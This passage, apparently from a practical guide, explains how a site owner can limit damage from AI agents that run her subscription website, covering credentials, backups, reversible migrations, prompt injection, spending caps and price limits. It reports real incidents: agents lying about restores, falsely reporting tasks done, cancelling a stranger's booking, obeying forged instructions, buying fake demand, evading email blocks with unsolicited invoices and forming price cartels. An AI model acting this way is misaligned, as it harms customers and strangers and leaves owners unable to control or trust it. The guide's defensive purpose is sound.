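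On the example site, a system that wrongly blocked 3% of changes would block 18 a month. At ten minutes each, the owner would spend three hours a month unblocking them. That time is worth spending to protect the database, but perhaps not to protect the wording of help pages, which she can restore in a minute.

Making an agent's actions reversible often preserves more of its value than forbidding them. For example, if deletions take effect after 48 hours, the agent can still delete whatever it needs to, and the owner has two days to reverse a mistake.

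### Credentials for the example site

The owner can divide access as follows:

| Holder | Credentials | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent building a change | Test-mode payment key, staging database login | Anything on staging | Reach production |
| Agent investigating a live fault | Read-only payment key and database login | Read the records it needs | Change records or charge cards |
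| Live server | Restricted live payment key, limited database login | Open checkouts, cancel subscriptions, add and edit records | Send payouts, remove tables |
| Program that changes the database's structure | Separate database login | Add tables and columns | Remove them without the owner's approval |
| Backup program | Login to a separate backup account | Add copies | Replace or delete copies |
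| Owner | Full access, from her own computer | Everything | |

Staging needs its own database as well as its own password. Otherwise it would share a database with production, as in Replit's original design. The read-only login should hide personal details, because an agent can leak data even if it has no permission to change it.

Some hosting companies support this division. Abdelwahab writes that a Railway administrator can mark production as restricted, which lets other members release new code to it but not read its keys, logs or settings. An agent with this membership could publish changes without seeing the live payment key.

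However, the code that the agent publishes runs with the server's credentials, so it could expose or use a payment key that the agent never saw. The live server in the table therefore has a restricted key and a limited database login, which prevent the new code from sending payouts or deleting whole database tables. The code could still mark all 2,000 subscriptions as cancelled, because the server needs permission to edit subscriptions.

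The owner should test the agent's permissions instead of trusting the settings page. She can create an empty table in production and try to delete it with the agent's credentials; the deletion should fail. She should also search every file the agent can open for old keys and replace any she finds. Short-lived tokens help because a token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it a month later.

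Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents to Railway through predefined tools with short-lived tokens, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because a fixed list of tools prevents only the actions that no tool on the list can perform.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, a delete command marks an item, hides it from ordinary use and starts a timer. The system erases the item only when the timer runs out, and until then anyone with permission can restore it. Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API after the PocketOS incident, and Abdelwahab says the company now delays the deletion of backups too. The owner can do the same for individual records by giving each deleted record a "deleted on" date and having a separate program erase it after the delay.

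Delaying permanent deletion helps only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before an owner who takes weekends off returns to work. Each deletion should therefore trigger an alert to the owner. The agent's credential also must not allow it to shorten the delay or empty the list of deleted items.

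Delayed deletion does not protect against overwriting. If the agent sets every subscriber's price to zero, the records still exist but the prices are wrong, so the owner needs an earlier copy to restore them.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot alter or delete it. The example site should store its copies with a different company, or at least under a different account with its own login. The production system should be able to add copies there but not remove them. The backup account should keep each copy for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, so that if a fault is discovered after two weeks, a copy from before the fault still exists.

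The age of the newest backup determines how much data the site loses. With a nightly backup, the site can lose up to a day of records, or about 50 checkouts and 67 renewals. With a three-month-old backup, like the one PocketOS first restored, it would lose about 4,500 checkouts. Many databases can also save a continuous log of changes, which lets the owner restore the nightly copy and replay the log up to the minute before the fault. That log also has to be stored in the separate account.

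### Rehearsing a restore

A backup program can report success every night while saving empty or incomplete files. The backup of the lost television season failed, according to TV4. In Lemkin's case, a restore was available, but the agent told him it was not. An owner who has restored her own site before does not have to rely on an agent's answer or wait for a hosting company to reply at the weekend.

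A monthly rehearsal on the example site could go like this:

1. Create a new, empty database with no connection to the live site.
2. Switch off email and give the restored copy no live payment key, so that it cannot write to customers or charge them.
3. Restore last night's backup using only the backup account and written instructions.
4. Count the subscribers and compare the total with the live site.
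5. Look up a purchase made shortly before the backup and check that it is there.
6. Open the site against the restored database, log in as a test subscriber and submit a request.
7. Record how long the restore took, then delete the copy.

If the test restore takes four hours, the site would miss about eight checkouts during a real one. The instructions should also explain how to log in to the hosting company and the backup account if the usual computer is unavailable. The copy should be deleted at the end because it contains real customers' data.

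### Replacing a column in reversible steps

Agents often need to change how a database stores data, and a careless change can make a rollback fail. Suppose the example site stores each subscriber's price in dollars, in a column called `price`. The agent is switching to cents, in a column called `price_cents`, to match the payment processor.

The quick method creates the new column, fills it, removes the old `price` column and releases the new code, all at once. If the new code is faulty and the owner reinstalls the old version, every page that uses `price` will fail. Restoring the database would bring the column back but lose every signup since the change.

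The safer method keeps both columns for a while:

| Step | Change | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty `price_cents` column | Remove it |
| 2 | Release code that writes to both columns but reads `price` | Release the previous code |
| 3 | Fill in `price_cents` for existing subscribers | Empty the column |
| 4 | Compare the two columns for every subscriber | No need, since this step changes nothing |
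| 5 | Release code that reads `price_cents` but writes to both | Release the code from step 2 |
| 6 | After two weeks, stop writing to `price` | Release the code from step 5, then copy newer values into `price` |
| 7 | Remove `price` | Restore the column from a backup |

In one common database language, steps 1, 3 and 4 are short:

```
-- Step 1
alter table subscriptions add column price_cents integer;

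-- Step 3
update subscriptions
set price_cents = round(price * 100)
where price_cents is null;

-- Step 4: the answer should be 0
select count(*) from subscriptions
where price_cents is distinct from round(price * 100);
```

The order matters because if the agent filled `price_cents` before releasing the code that writes to both columns, anyone who subscribed in between would have no value in it. Step 4 would catch this, as well as a more awkward problem where the owner returns to the original code for a day and that code updates `price` but not `price_cents`. She would then have to empty the new column and refill it before going on.

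Until step 6, the old column stays current, so the owner can go back without losing any signups. From step 6, new subscribers have no value in `price`, so the database must allow it to be blank. Only step 7 destroys information. The agent can carry out the first six steps alone, but the program that changes the database's structure doesn't run step 7 until the owner approves it.

Tools that update a database automatically may skip these steps. Replit now gives each published app a production database separate from its development one, but when the owner publishes a new version, Replit applies table and column changes from development to production. An agent that replaces a column in development could cause problems in production unless someone checks the changes before publishing.

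### What a rollback cannot restore

Events outside the site need a new action to correct them, and even a successful rollback can leave repairs to do:

| What the fault did | Can a rollback reverse it? | What else the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Installed faulty code | Yes | Repair any records the code changed |
| Deleted or overwrote records | Yes, from a backup | Re-enter what happened after the backup |
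| Charged cards twice | No | Refund the second charge and tell the customers |
| Emailed a wrong price to 2,000 subscribers | No | Send a correction |
| Exposed a payment key | No | Replace the key and look for misuse |
| Exposed customers' requests | No | Tell the people affected |
| Made unnecessary AI calls | No | Pay the bill, unless a spending cap stopped the calls |

Correcting a mistake does not reverse all of its effects. A customer who is charged twice and then refunded has still seen both charges on a statement, and may have been short of money until the refund came through. If an incorrect email goes out to subscribers, some will act on it before the correction arrives.

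Restoring the database can also create new faults, because the payment processor's records stay current. Suppose the example site's database is lost at 6 p.m. and the last backup ran at 2 a.m. The restored database lacks about 33 checkouts and 45 renewals from the 16 hours in between. The processor has charged all of those customers and will keep charging the new subscribers every month, although the site has no account for them. Crane described the same problem after he restored the old backup. Stripe continued to bill his newer customers, who were missing from his database.

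After a site is restored from a backup, Stripe will not resend webhooks that the site had already acknowledged, so the owner has to download the payments made since the backup and recreate the missing records from them.

The restored database has also lost its record of what the site did during those 16 hours. A program that sends waiting emails may resend messages that customers received that morning, because the database marks them as unsent. If the site has its own billing program, that program may charge cards a second time for renewals that the database marks as unpaid. Idempotency keys prevent the second charge only until Stripe deletes them.

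For this reason, the owner should keep the email and billing programs switched off while she restores the database. She then adds the missing payments and cancellations from the processor's records, and marks the emails that the email provider has already delivered. Next she reconciles payments, deliveries and active subscriptions, and resolves any differences. She should switch billing and email back on only after these steps are complete.

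## Hostile input and the site's own AI calls

No outsider was involved in the deletions at Replit, Amazon or PocketOS. But a public site constantly receives text from strangers, and an agent that runs the site reads much of it. On the example site, the agent reads support messages and reviews to answer them, and bug reports to find out what to repair. It also reads error logs, which look like internal records but often contain what a visitor typed into the form that failed.

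*Prompt injection* is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's message as one stretch of text. By contrast, software sends a database the command and the customer's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions more weight than text from elsewhere, which makes a model less likely to follow the wrong text but doesn't rule it out.

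A stranger's text can also reach an agent through another agent. Suppose one agent on the example site answers support messages and adds any faults to a task list, and a second works through the list each evening and publishes repairs. A stranger cannot write to the second agent directly, but a sentence from a support message may end up in the list, where it looks like part of the owner's instructions.

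### Untrusted text, private data and the power to act

A prompt injection can do no more than the agent can. The danger is greatest when one agent reads untrusted text, can see private data and can act. Sending an email counts as acting because it can leak data.

| Agent on the example site | Reads strangers' text | Sees private data | Can act | Worst likely result of an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
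| Sorts reviews into praise and complaints | Yes | No | No | Some reviews land in the wrong group |
| Writes the owner a weekly revenue report | No | Yes | No | None, since strangers' text does not reach it |
| Answers support emails and can look up any account | Yes | Yes | Yes | A stranger receives a subscriber's past requests |
| Repairs faults from bug reports and publishes the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | New code exposes data or charges wrong amounts |

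The last agent is the most exposed, because the code it publishes runs with the live server's credentials.

Removing any one of the three reduces the danger. The owner could have one agent, with no credentials, read the bug reports and fill in a form with fixed choices, such as which page failed and whether the customer saw an error. The agent that repairs the site would receive only the form. A free-text box would let an injection through, so the repair agent has to reproduce the fault on staging without the customer's description. That takes longer and will sometimes fail for faults that only a detailed report explains.

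### Why a low success rate is still a problem

An attacker can usually retry an attack with almost no effort, so one that works on only 1% of attempts can still be a significant risk. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for pass@k.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
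|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are not independent. A message that failed once may fail every time, which helps the owner, but an attacker can change the wording after each failure, and a message that works on one site may work on others that use the same model. So a developer's resistance rate means little unless they also state how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attackers could adapt, and what tools the agent had. An owner can limit how many messages one account may send in an hour, but she should still plan for an attempt to succeed.

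### Two weeks of attempts to break six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes what happened when people tried this on agents with real tools. In February 2026, the team gave agents email accounts, file storage, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, all through OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to such tools. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some as ordinary users and some as attackers.

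The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. Some agents passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it was not.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent gave it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. After the agent revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email that contained the password. It had no tool for deleting single emails, and after more pressure it offered to reset its whole email account. The agent asked her, rather than its owner, to approve this drastic step. She did, and the agent lost access to its mail without having reliably checked that the password was gone.

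This attack needed only a persistent person without authority, not a hidden instruction. A customer can talk a support agent into a discount in the same way. On the example site, someone could ask the agent to close another subscriber's account. The server should therefore use the customer's login, not the name given in the message, to decide whose account the agent may act on.

Shapira and colleagues ran an exploratory study to show that such weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each, and they give no failure rates. Their setup also made harm easier. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line and could rewrite their own instructions, and the team let untrusted people into the agents' chat channels, against OpenClaw's security advice. An owner can restrict command-line use and prevent her agent from rewriting its instructions, but she cannot fully keep untrusted people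 out if the agent answers their support messages.

### Failures in the AI integration

The AI feature that answers subscribers' requests on the example site can fail without an attacker. It is separate from the agent that maintains the site, but the agent can break it with an ordinary edit.

The site's own AI calls can fail because the same request can produce different replies. For example, the server may receive a sentence when its code needs a list with three fields. The server should check the format of each reply, retry once if the format is wrong, and show the subscriber an error if the retry also fails. This check does not catch wrong content in a correctly formatted reply.

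The model can also change. AI companies retire old models, and calls to a retired model fail. If the site uses a general model name that points to the newest version, its answers may change even if nobody has edited the site. Naming an exact version prevents this, but the owner then has to note when that version will be retired and test a replacement beforehand.

An agent can easily damage the prompt, the standing instructions that the site sends with each AI request. It might add a sentence to fix one subscriber's complaint and make other answers worse. The site's usual tests would still pass because the code has not changed. A regression test, which checks that what used to work still does, would run the new prompt on a set of past requests and compare the results with what the owner accepts. The set has to be fairly large. If a new prompt spoils 3% of answers, a set of 20 requests has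 a 46% chance of including at least one spoiled answer, and a set of 100 has a 95% chance.

Each call also sends a subscriber's words to another company. An agent might add the subscriber's name, email address and past requests to the prompt to improve the answers. This might work, but the site would disclose personal data that its customers never agreed to share. The server can prevent this by including only the fields on a short permitted list, which the agent cannot change without the owner's approval.

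### Credits that do not match the bill

The site can lose money on the packs of 100 extra requests, because a customer pays one credit per request while the AI company charges the site by the token. Suppose a pack sells for $8 and an average request costs the site $0.05, so a pack costs $5 to serve. If a customer pastes in long documents that cost $0.20 per request, the pack costs $20 to serve and the site loses $12. The site can limit the length of a request or charge more credits for long ones.

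Requests that arrive together cause a second mismatch. If the server reads the balance, calls the AI model and only then subtracts the credit, a customer with one credit left can send ten requests at once and receive ten answers. This is the same race as the one between two copies of a payment message. The server should subtract the credit first, in a single step that fails when the balance is zero:

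```
update accounts
set credits = credits - 1
where id = 4127 and credits > 0;
```

If the database reports that it changed no record, the server makes no call. If the call fails, the server returns the credit only once. The AI company may still charge for a reply that the site rejected, so the owner should compare the site's record of calls with the bill. That comparison may have to wait, because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in billing reports, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

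### How a bill runs away

Suppose each subscriber makes 40 requests a month. At $0.05 per request, the AI integration costs $4,000 a month, or about $133 a day. One night, the AI company changes the model, and every reply arrives in a format that the server rejects. The agent had earlier written code that retries each request until the server accepts the reply, so the server now makes 10 calls a second.

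10 calls × $0.05 = $0.50 a second = $1,800 an hour = $43,200 a day

The site's monthly revenue of $20,000 is gone in just over 11 hours. Retries can also multiply without an endless loop. If the browser, the server and the AI company's library each make up to three attempts, one click can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls.

Small repeated charges are easy to miss. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes how his coding agent got stuck in a loop reviewing the same data while he was travelling. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of almost $500, and he got no refund. His prepaid credit would normally have limited the loss, but he had allowed automatic top-ups and set no limit on them.

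Large companies miss runaway costs too. Jacobs relays a Financial Times report in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* about a project that used Claude Sonnet to match author information with product listings. The project failed, and it ran 860% over budget without anyone noticing for five months. Its total cost was $1.8 million, which implies an original budget of about $190,000 and an overrun of about $1.6 million. In a logistics project, staff took more than two weeks to notice $134,000 of extra spending.

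PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* draws on the same newspaper report, so it does not independently confirm the figures. In the reply Jacobs quotes, Amazon objects to "cherry-picking small, isolated examples" but does not dispute the amounts. Amazon's engineers reportedly said the same kinds of mistake had been "trivially cheap" in conventional software. A loop in conventional software mostly wastes time on a computer the company already pays for, while a loop of AI calls adds a charge with each call.

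### Alerts and hard caps

An alert notifies someone when spending passes a set amount, while a hard cap makes further calls fail. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services should turn on hard caps by default, because an alert sent at midnight has no effect until someone wakes up. He answers the objection that businesses do not want their sites to return errors by arguing that most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more.

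That is probably true of the example site, but the errors have a cost too. Suppose the loop starts at 1 a.m. on the 16th, when the site has already spent $2,000 that month, and ignore the little that subscribers use at night:

| Protection | When the loop stops | Cost of the loop | Effect on subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at $3,000, which the owner reads at 8 a.m. | 8 a.m. | $12,600 | The feature fails until she repairs it |
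| Monthly hard cap of $6,000 that acts ten minutes late | About 3:23 a.m. | $4,300 | The feature is off until she raises the cap or the month ends |
| The site's own daily limit of $400 | About 1:13 a.m. | $400 | The feature is off until midnight or until she resets the limit |

If the owner were away for the rest of the month, the monthly cap would still limit the loss from the loop to $4,300. But 2,000 subscribers would go without the feature for about half a month, and they would have paid around $10,000 for that time. A daily limit suits a subscription site better, because the feature comes back the next day if the fault was temporary.

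A limit of 100 calls a day per subscriber would cap the cost of a loop on one person's request at $5 a day, and everyone else would keep the service. A fault that affects every subscriber could still cost 2,000 × $5 = $10,000 a day, so the site also needs a total limit. The server should count each call toward both limits before making it, because a counter that records only successful replies would stay at zero throughout the loop above.

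The agent can remove a limit in the site's code, so the owner should also set a hard cap in their account with the AI company, under a login the agent cannot use.

### What the AI companies' caps do

Hard spending limits are fairly new at some companies. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates its own to 22 July 2026. Before then, a user reported in *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed project limits now only sent notifications, although the documentation still described them as hard limits. OpenAI's *Spend limits* now distinguishes alerts, which do not stop spending, from hard limits, which make requests fail. An owner can test a cap by setting a very low one on a separate project and sending requests until they fail.

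*Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announces spending caps that take effect within minutes. An earlier version had a delay of about ten minutes, during which users pay for any spending over the cap, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. In the example, a ten-minute delay costs $300.

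Under Google Cloud's rules, if the owner lifts the cap by hand at 8 a.m. to restore the service, the cap will not apply again that month unless she also raises its amount. If she doesn't and the loop is still running, she has removed the only limit on it.

The AI company sets some spending caps according to the customer's tier. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. The example site spends $4,000 a month, so it needs the highest tier. At that tier, the loop could run for more than four and a half days before reaching the cap, so the owner has to set a lower limit herself.

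A company's cap can also stop a site that has done nothing wrong. *[Bug/Support] Tier 3-eligible billing account stuck on Tier 1* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, contains several such complaints. One customer paid €1,454 on 1 July and found on 17 July that Google had moved his account to a lower tier with a cap of about $250, which paused every project linked to it. Another reported an 18-hour outage. An automated email from Google in August listed payment failures and fraud protection among the possible reasons, and a Google employee later apologised in the thread. These are the customers' own reports, and the thread doesn't show how many others had no trouble. They are still a good reason to prepare a fallback, such as a second AI company's model that the owner has already tested.

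The site's code also has to recognise when the site has reached a cap. Anthropic then returns error 429, which services commonly use to signal that a program should slow down. If the server responds to every 429 by waiting and retrying, subscribers will watch a progress bar for an answer that cannot come until the cap lifts.

### Customers who send an agent

Customers have begun to use their own agents, which can misuse a site even when the customer means no harm. In August 2026, an Australian man named Andrew asked an assistant, OpenClaw running on Claude, to book him a popular gym class. According to TechSpot, it found a way to reserve places well before the normal booking window opened. Andrew also asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class, where he was fourth. It cancelled the booking of the person in first place to test whether the system would allow this,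 and told Andrew that he was now third. He asked it to restore that person's place, but it could not.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The details come from Andrew and the assistant's messages to him. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports no charges and explains that the relevant offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had only asked for a place in a class, so a site owner in the gym's position may have little chance of holding anyone responsible.

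The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, treats the case as *specification gaming*, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It advises people to approve and monitor their agents' actions, particularly when these could affect other users. Companies with online services, it says, should scan their software for weaknesses and properly check who is using it.

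The gym's website showed its members limits that the system underneath did not enforce. Most people use only the buttons on a page, so a gap of this kind can go unnoticed for years. An agent can send requests straight to the server, and may try several before one works. On the example site, the cancel button sends the number of a subscription, and the server has to check whose it is:

```
when a logged-in customer asks to cancel subscription N:
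    look up who owns subscription N
    if the owner is not this customer:
        refuse, record the attempt and stop
    cancel subscription N
```

Without the middle lines, the button still works for every honest customer, but a customer's agent could cancel all 2,000 subscriptions by trying one number after another. The owner can test for this on staging by logging in to one account and trying to read, change and cancel what belongs to another. She should test every limit the pages mention in the same way, such as one free trial per person.

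Blocking customers' agents altogether would turn away sales. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery and does not list it on Amazon. Around Christmas, she began receiving orders from anonymous Amazon email addresses. An experimental Amazon tool had copied her listings and was buying from her shop for Amazon's customers. She did not mind at first, because the orders brought in business, but then people started complaining. A merchant in her position has to handle complaints about listings she did not write, from buyers whose real email addresses she may not have.

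## Prices, refunds and promises made by agents

An owner's agent can also commit her to terms she never chose. Suppose the example site's agent decides that $10 a month is too much and lowers the price to $4. The page shows $4, the payment processor charges $4, and the server switches on the subscription, all without error. But each subscriber still costs the site about $2 a month in AI calls, so the monthly margin per subscriber falls from $8 to $2. The site would need four times as many subscribers to earn the same amount.

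When an agent sets a wrong price or grants an undeserved refund, the software does what the agent intended, unlike when a coding error causes a wrong charge. Software tests rarely catch these bad decisions because they check the software against a stated requirement, and the agent's decision has become the requirement. If the agent wrongly cuts a price from $10 to $4, a test that customers pay the listed price still passes. An undeserved refund produces the same log entry as a deserved one. Comparing transactions with the owner's price list would reveal the $4 charges, but not an undeserved refund.

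### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon's staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

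Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful items, but the shop lost money. For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss.

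Customers also persuaded the agent, Claudius, to give them discount codes and free goods. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days. An owner who corrects an agent in conversation can't assume the correction will last.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that its agent-run shop had far fewer weeks with losses in the second phase, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times before answering requests, and counts this among the most effective changes. But Anthropic changed many things during the phase, and staff grew tired of pressing for deals, so the improvement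 can't be credited to any one cause.

Anthropic also added a second agent to act as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund on a $10 item costs the shop $10, compared with $2.50 for a 25% discount. The chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so a second agent of this kind is a poor substitute for a fixed limit.

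Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so the agent had to ask a person before buying anything. People also stopped some decisions that neither agent had questioned. For example, both agents were ready to fix a price in advance for a large January purchase of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

### The Wall Street Journal's version

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Nearly 70 journalists negotiated with the agent on Slack, according to an article by the Journal's Joanna Stern that To Vima republished. When one journalist cited an invented company rule and told the agent to stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine, and gave them all away. By then, the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, though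 Stern later returned the PlayStation.

A newer model, working alongside a chief executive agent, resisted for a while. Then a journalist forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive agent's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. The forgery worked much like a prompt injection, except that the journalist presented it openly. Anthropic and Andon suggested that the long conversation history had made the agent lose track of its goals. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

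Both groups of customers were encouraged to test the agent, enjoyed it and risked nothing. They could watch each other's attempts in a shared channel. The newsroom machine had no locks or sensors, so it also relied on people to pay honestly. Most subscribers to the example site would never argue about $10 a month, so its owner can expect far fewer attempts per customer.

But ordinary shoppers do haggle when they can. Fortune (2024) describes people on social media comparing the discounts they had won from a negotiating chatbot. A bad price can also do more damage on a website than in the office shop, which could give away only the stock it had. A price of zero on a website applies to every visitor, and each new subscriber adds to the AI bill. The employee reported the mistake with the onions, but subscribers who receive a free month would have little reason to do the same.

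A website also has many customers at once, and Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, told Fortune (2026) that the agent is "really good" with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. He still thinks agents can already take over a vending machine business, but he has an interest in that conclusion because his company develops such agents.

### Twenty-four hours with an existing app

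Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a July 2026 trial that was closer to running a website. The group gave an agent control of GutCheck, an iOS app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The agent had the app's code, an email account, a computer with full administrator rights and $350. The group told it to grow the business as much as possible.

*GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) reports that the full instruction was harsher. Under it, the company would close permanently unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly within 24 hours, and unspent money would count for nothing.

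The agent sensibly began by reviewing the app's cash, users and code, and made several useful changes. It then spent most of the day looking for ways to advertise. Bot detection kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying advertisements. It sent mass emails to people who had tested the app. It also paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 testers and offered them an incentive to buy the app, which would have made the sales figures meaningless. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, first to a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and finally to free.

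Users rose from 61 to 66, and there was no new revenue. According to 褚, time ran out before the service could send the app to its testers, so the five new users probably came from elsewhere.

The title of the group's report puts the loss at $447, but the agent's balance fell from $350 to $250.50, a loss of $99.50. The French article *Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise* says the group never justifies the larger figure. The $347.50 difference may be the cost of running the model. The group's follow-up, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), counts both model costs and spending as losses. If the $447 also includes both, it is the more useful figure for an owner, who has to pay for both.

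A single run can show that an agent is capable of something, but not how often it does it. An agent that paid for fake demand in only one run out of 20 might do so in the one run that somebody watched. The run also had no comparison period without the agent, so the five users might have come anyway. The setup caused some of the trouble too, as a faulty payment service delayed the purchase of testers, and the browser used up the computer's memory and stopped work for three hours.

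Critics quoted by 褚 add that few people could raise a company's revenue in a day, and that the group set no limits on emails, spending or price changes. These objections weaken the trial as evidence that agents can't run a business, but they don't excuse the agent's methods, since it could have reported that it had found no honest way to meet the target.

In the follow-up, seven models each had $300 and 72 hours to make money. Together they sent 2,797 emails, but none earned anything from a customer. When email services blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. It used Stripe because Stripe emails invoices directly to recipients. Grok 4.5 used the same method to send $81 in invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

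The other models' failures did less harm. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 spent $58 on advertising and attracted 48 visitors, one of whom started a $19 order but never paid. Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views. Each model was run only once, so the trial can't be used to rank them, but it shows that the problem is not confined to one model or one app.

### How a revenue target can harm customers

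Suppose the owner of the example site tells her agent to raise monthly revenue. About 100 subscribers cancel each month. The agent replaces the cancel button with a contact form, and half of the subscribers who try to cancel give up until the following month. Those 50 subscribers each pay another $10, so revenue rises by $500. Every test passes because the form works.

If ten of those customers dispute the $10 charge with their banks, and the site also pays a $15 fee for each dispute, it loses $250. Only $100 of that is deducted from revenue, because the fees are an expense. The agent has therefore still raised revenue by $400, or by the full $500 in the first month if the disputes arrive later. The revenue target doesn't account for the $150 in fees or for the 40 people who paid for a month they did not want.

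Delaying refunds can raise a month's reported revenue without earning anything. If the agent delays $300 in refunds from the last week of October until November, October's revenue looks $300 higher and November's $300 lower. An agent judged on monthly revenue could do this every month.

Agents have used comparable tactics in simulations. Reece (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on an Andon Labs contest between vending machine agents, which all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* reports that agents in Andon's tests lied to customers and formed price cartels, and that newer models did so more. Agents might behave differently with real customers, but these results give owners little reason to expect a better model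 to solve the problem.

Claudius made the opposite mistake and gave too much away to customers who asked. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful was partly the cause. An owner therefore needs to limit both how much an agent can give customers and how much it can take from them.

A better target would be revenue after refunds and disputes, measured over three months, and the share of cancellations completed within a day. An agent could still game these measures, but it would have less reason to if it were given a narrower task, such as finding out why people abandon the checkout and proposing a fix.

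### Limits on prices, refunds and messages

The owner could set these limits in software that the agent cannot change:

| Decision | What the agent may do alone | What needs the owner's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Price for new subscribers | Choose between $9 and $12, once a month | Any other price or a second change |
| Price for existing subscribers | Nothing | Every change |
| Refunds | Pay up to $10 each and $100 a day | Larger amounts, refusals and delays of over two days |
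| Marketing messages | Send one per customer a month | Further messages and any mass mailing |
| Invoices | Nothing | Every invoice |
| Cancellation page | Nothing | Every change |

The price range limits how much a bad decision can cost. With 50 checkouts a day, charging $9 instead of $10 costs at most $50 a day in first payments.

Refunds need a daily total as well as a limit on each one. Otherwise the agent could refund all 2,000 subscribers $10 each, a total of $20,000, without a single refund large enough to require approval. The check could work like this:

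```
when the agent asks to refund amount A on payment P:
    begin transaction
        lock today's refund total and the record of payment P
        if A plus earlier refunds on P exceeds what the customer paid:
            refuse and stop
        if A is over $10, or today's total plus A is over $100:
            send the request to the owner and stop
        add A to today's total and to the refunds on P
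        save the refund as waiting to be sent
    commit transaction
```

The lock stops simultaneous requests from all passing the check, and a separate program then sends the waiting refunds with an idempotency key. At worst, the agent could give away $3,000 in a 30-day month, so the owner may want a monthly limit too. A ceiling doesn't help a customer whose refund the agent ignores, so the software also has to send the owner any request still open after two days.

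The message limit has to count every channel. Qwen and Grok got around email limits by sending invoices, so the agent's payment key should not allow it to create invoices.

Numerical limits don't control what the agent promises in a message. For replies about prices and refunds, the agent could choose from wording the owner has approved, with the amounts filled in from the database. It could answer other questions freely, while a filter holds back any reply that mentions money. The filter will miss some promises ("you won't pay a thing until March") and delay some harmless replies. The owner will spend more time reviewing held replies if more customers write in.

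### Who is bound by what an agent says

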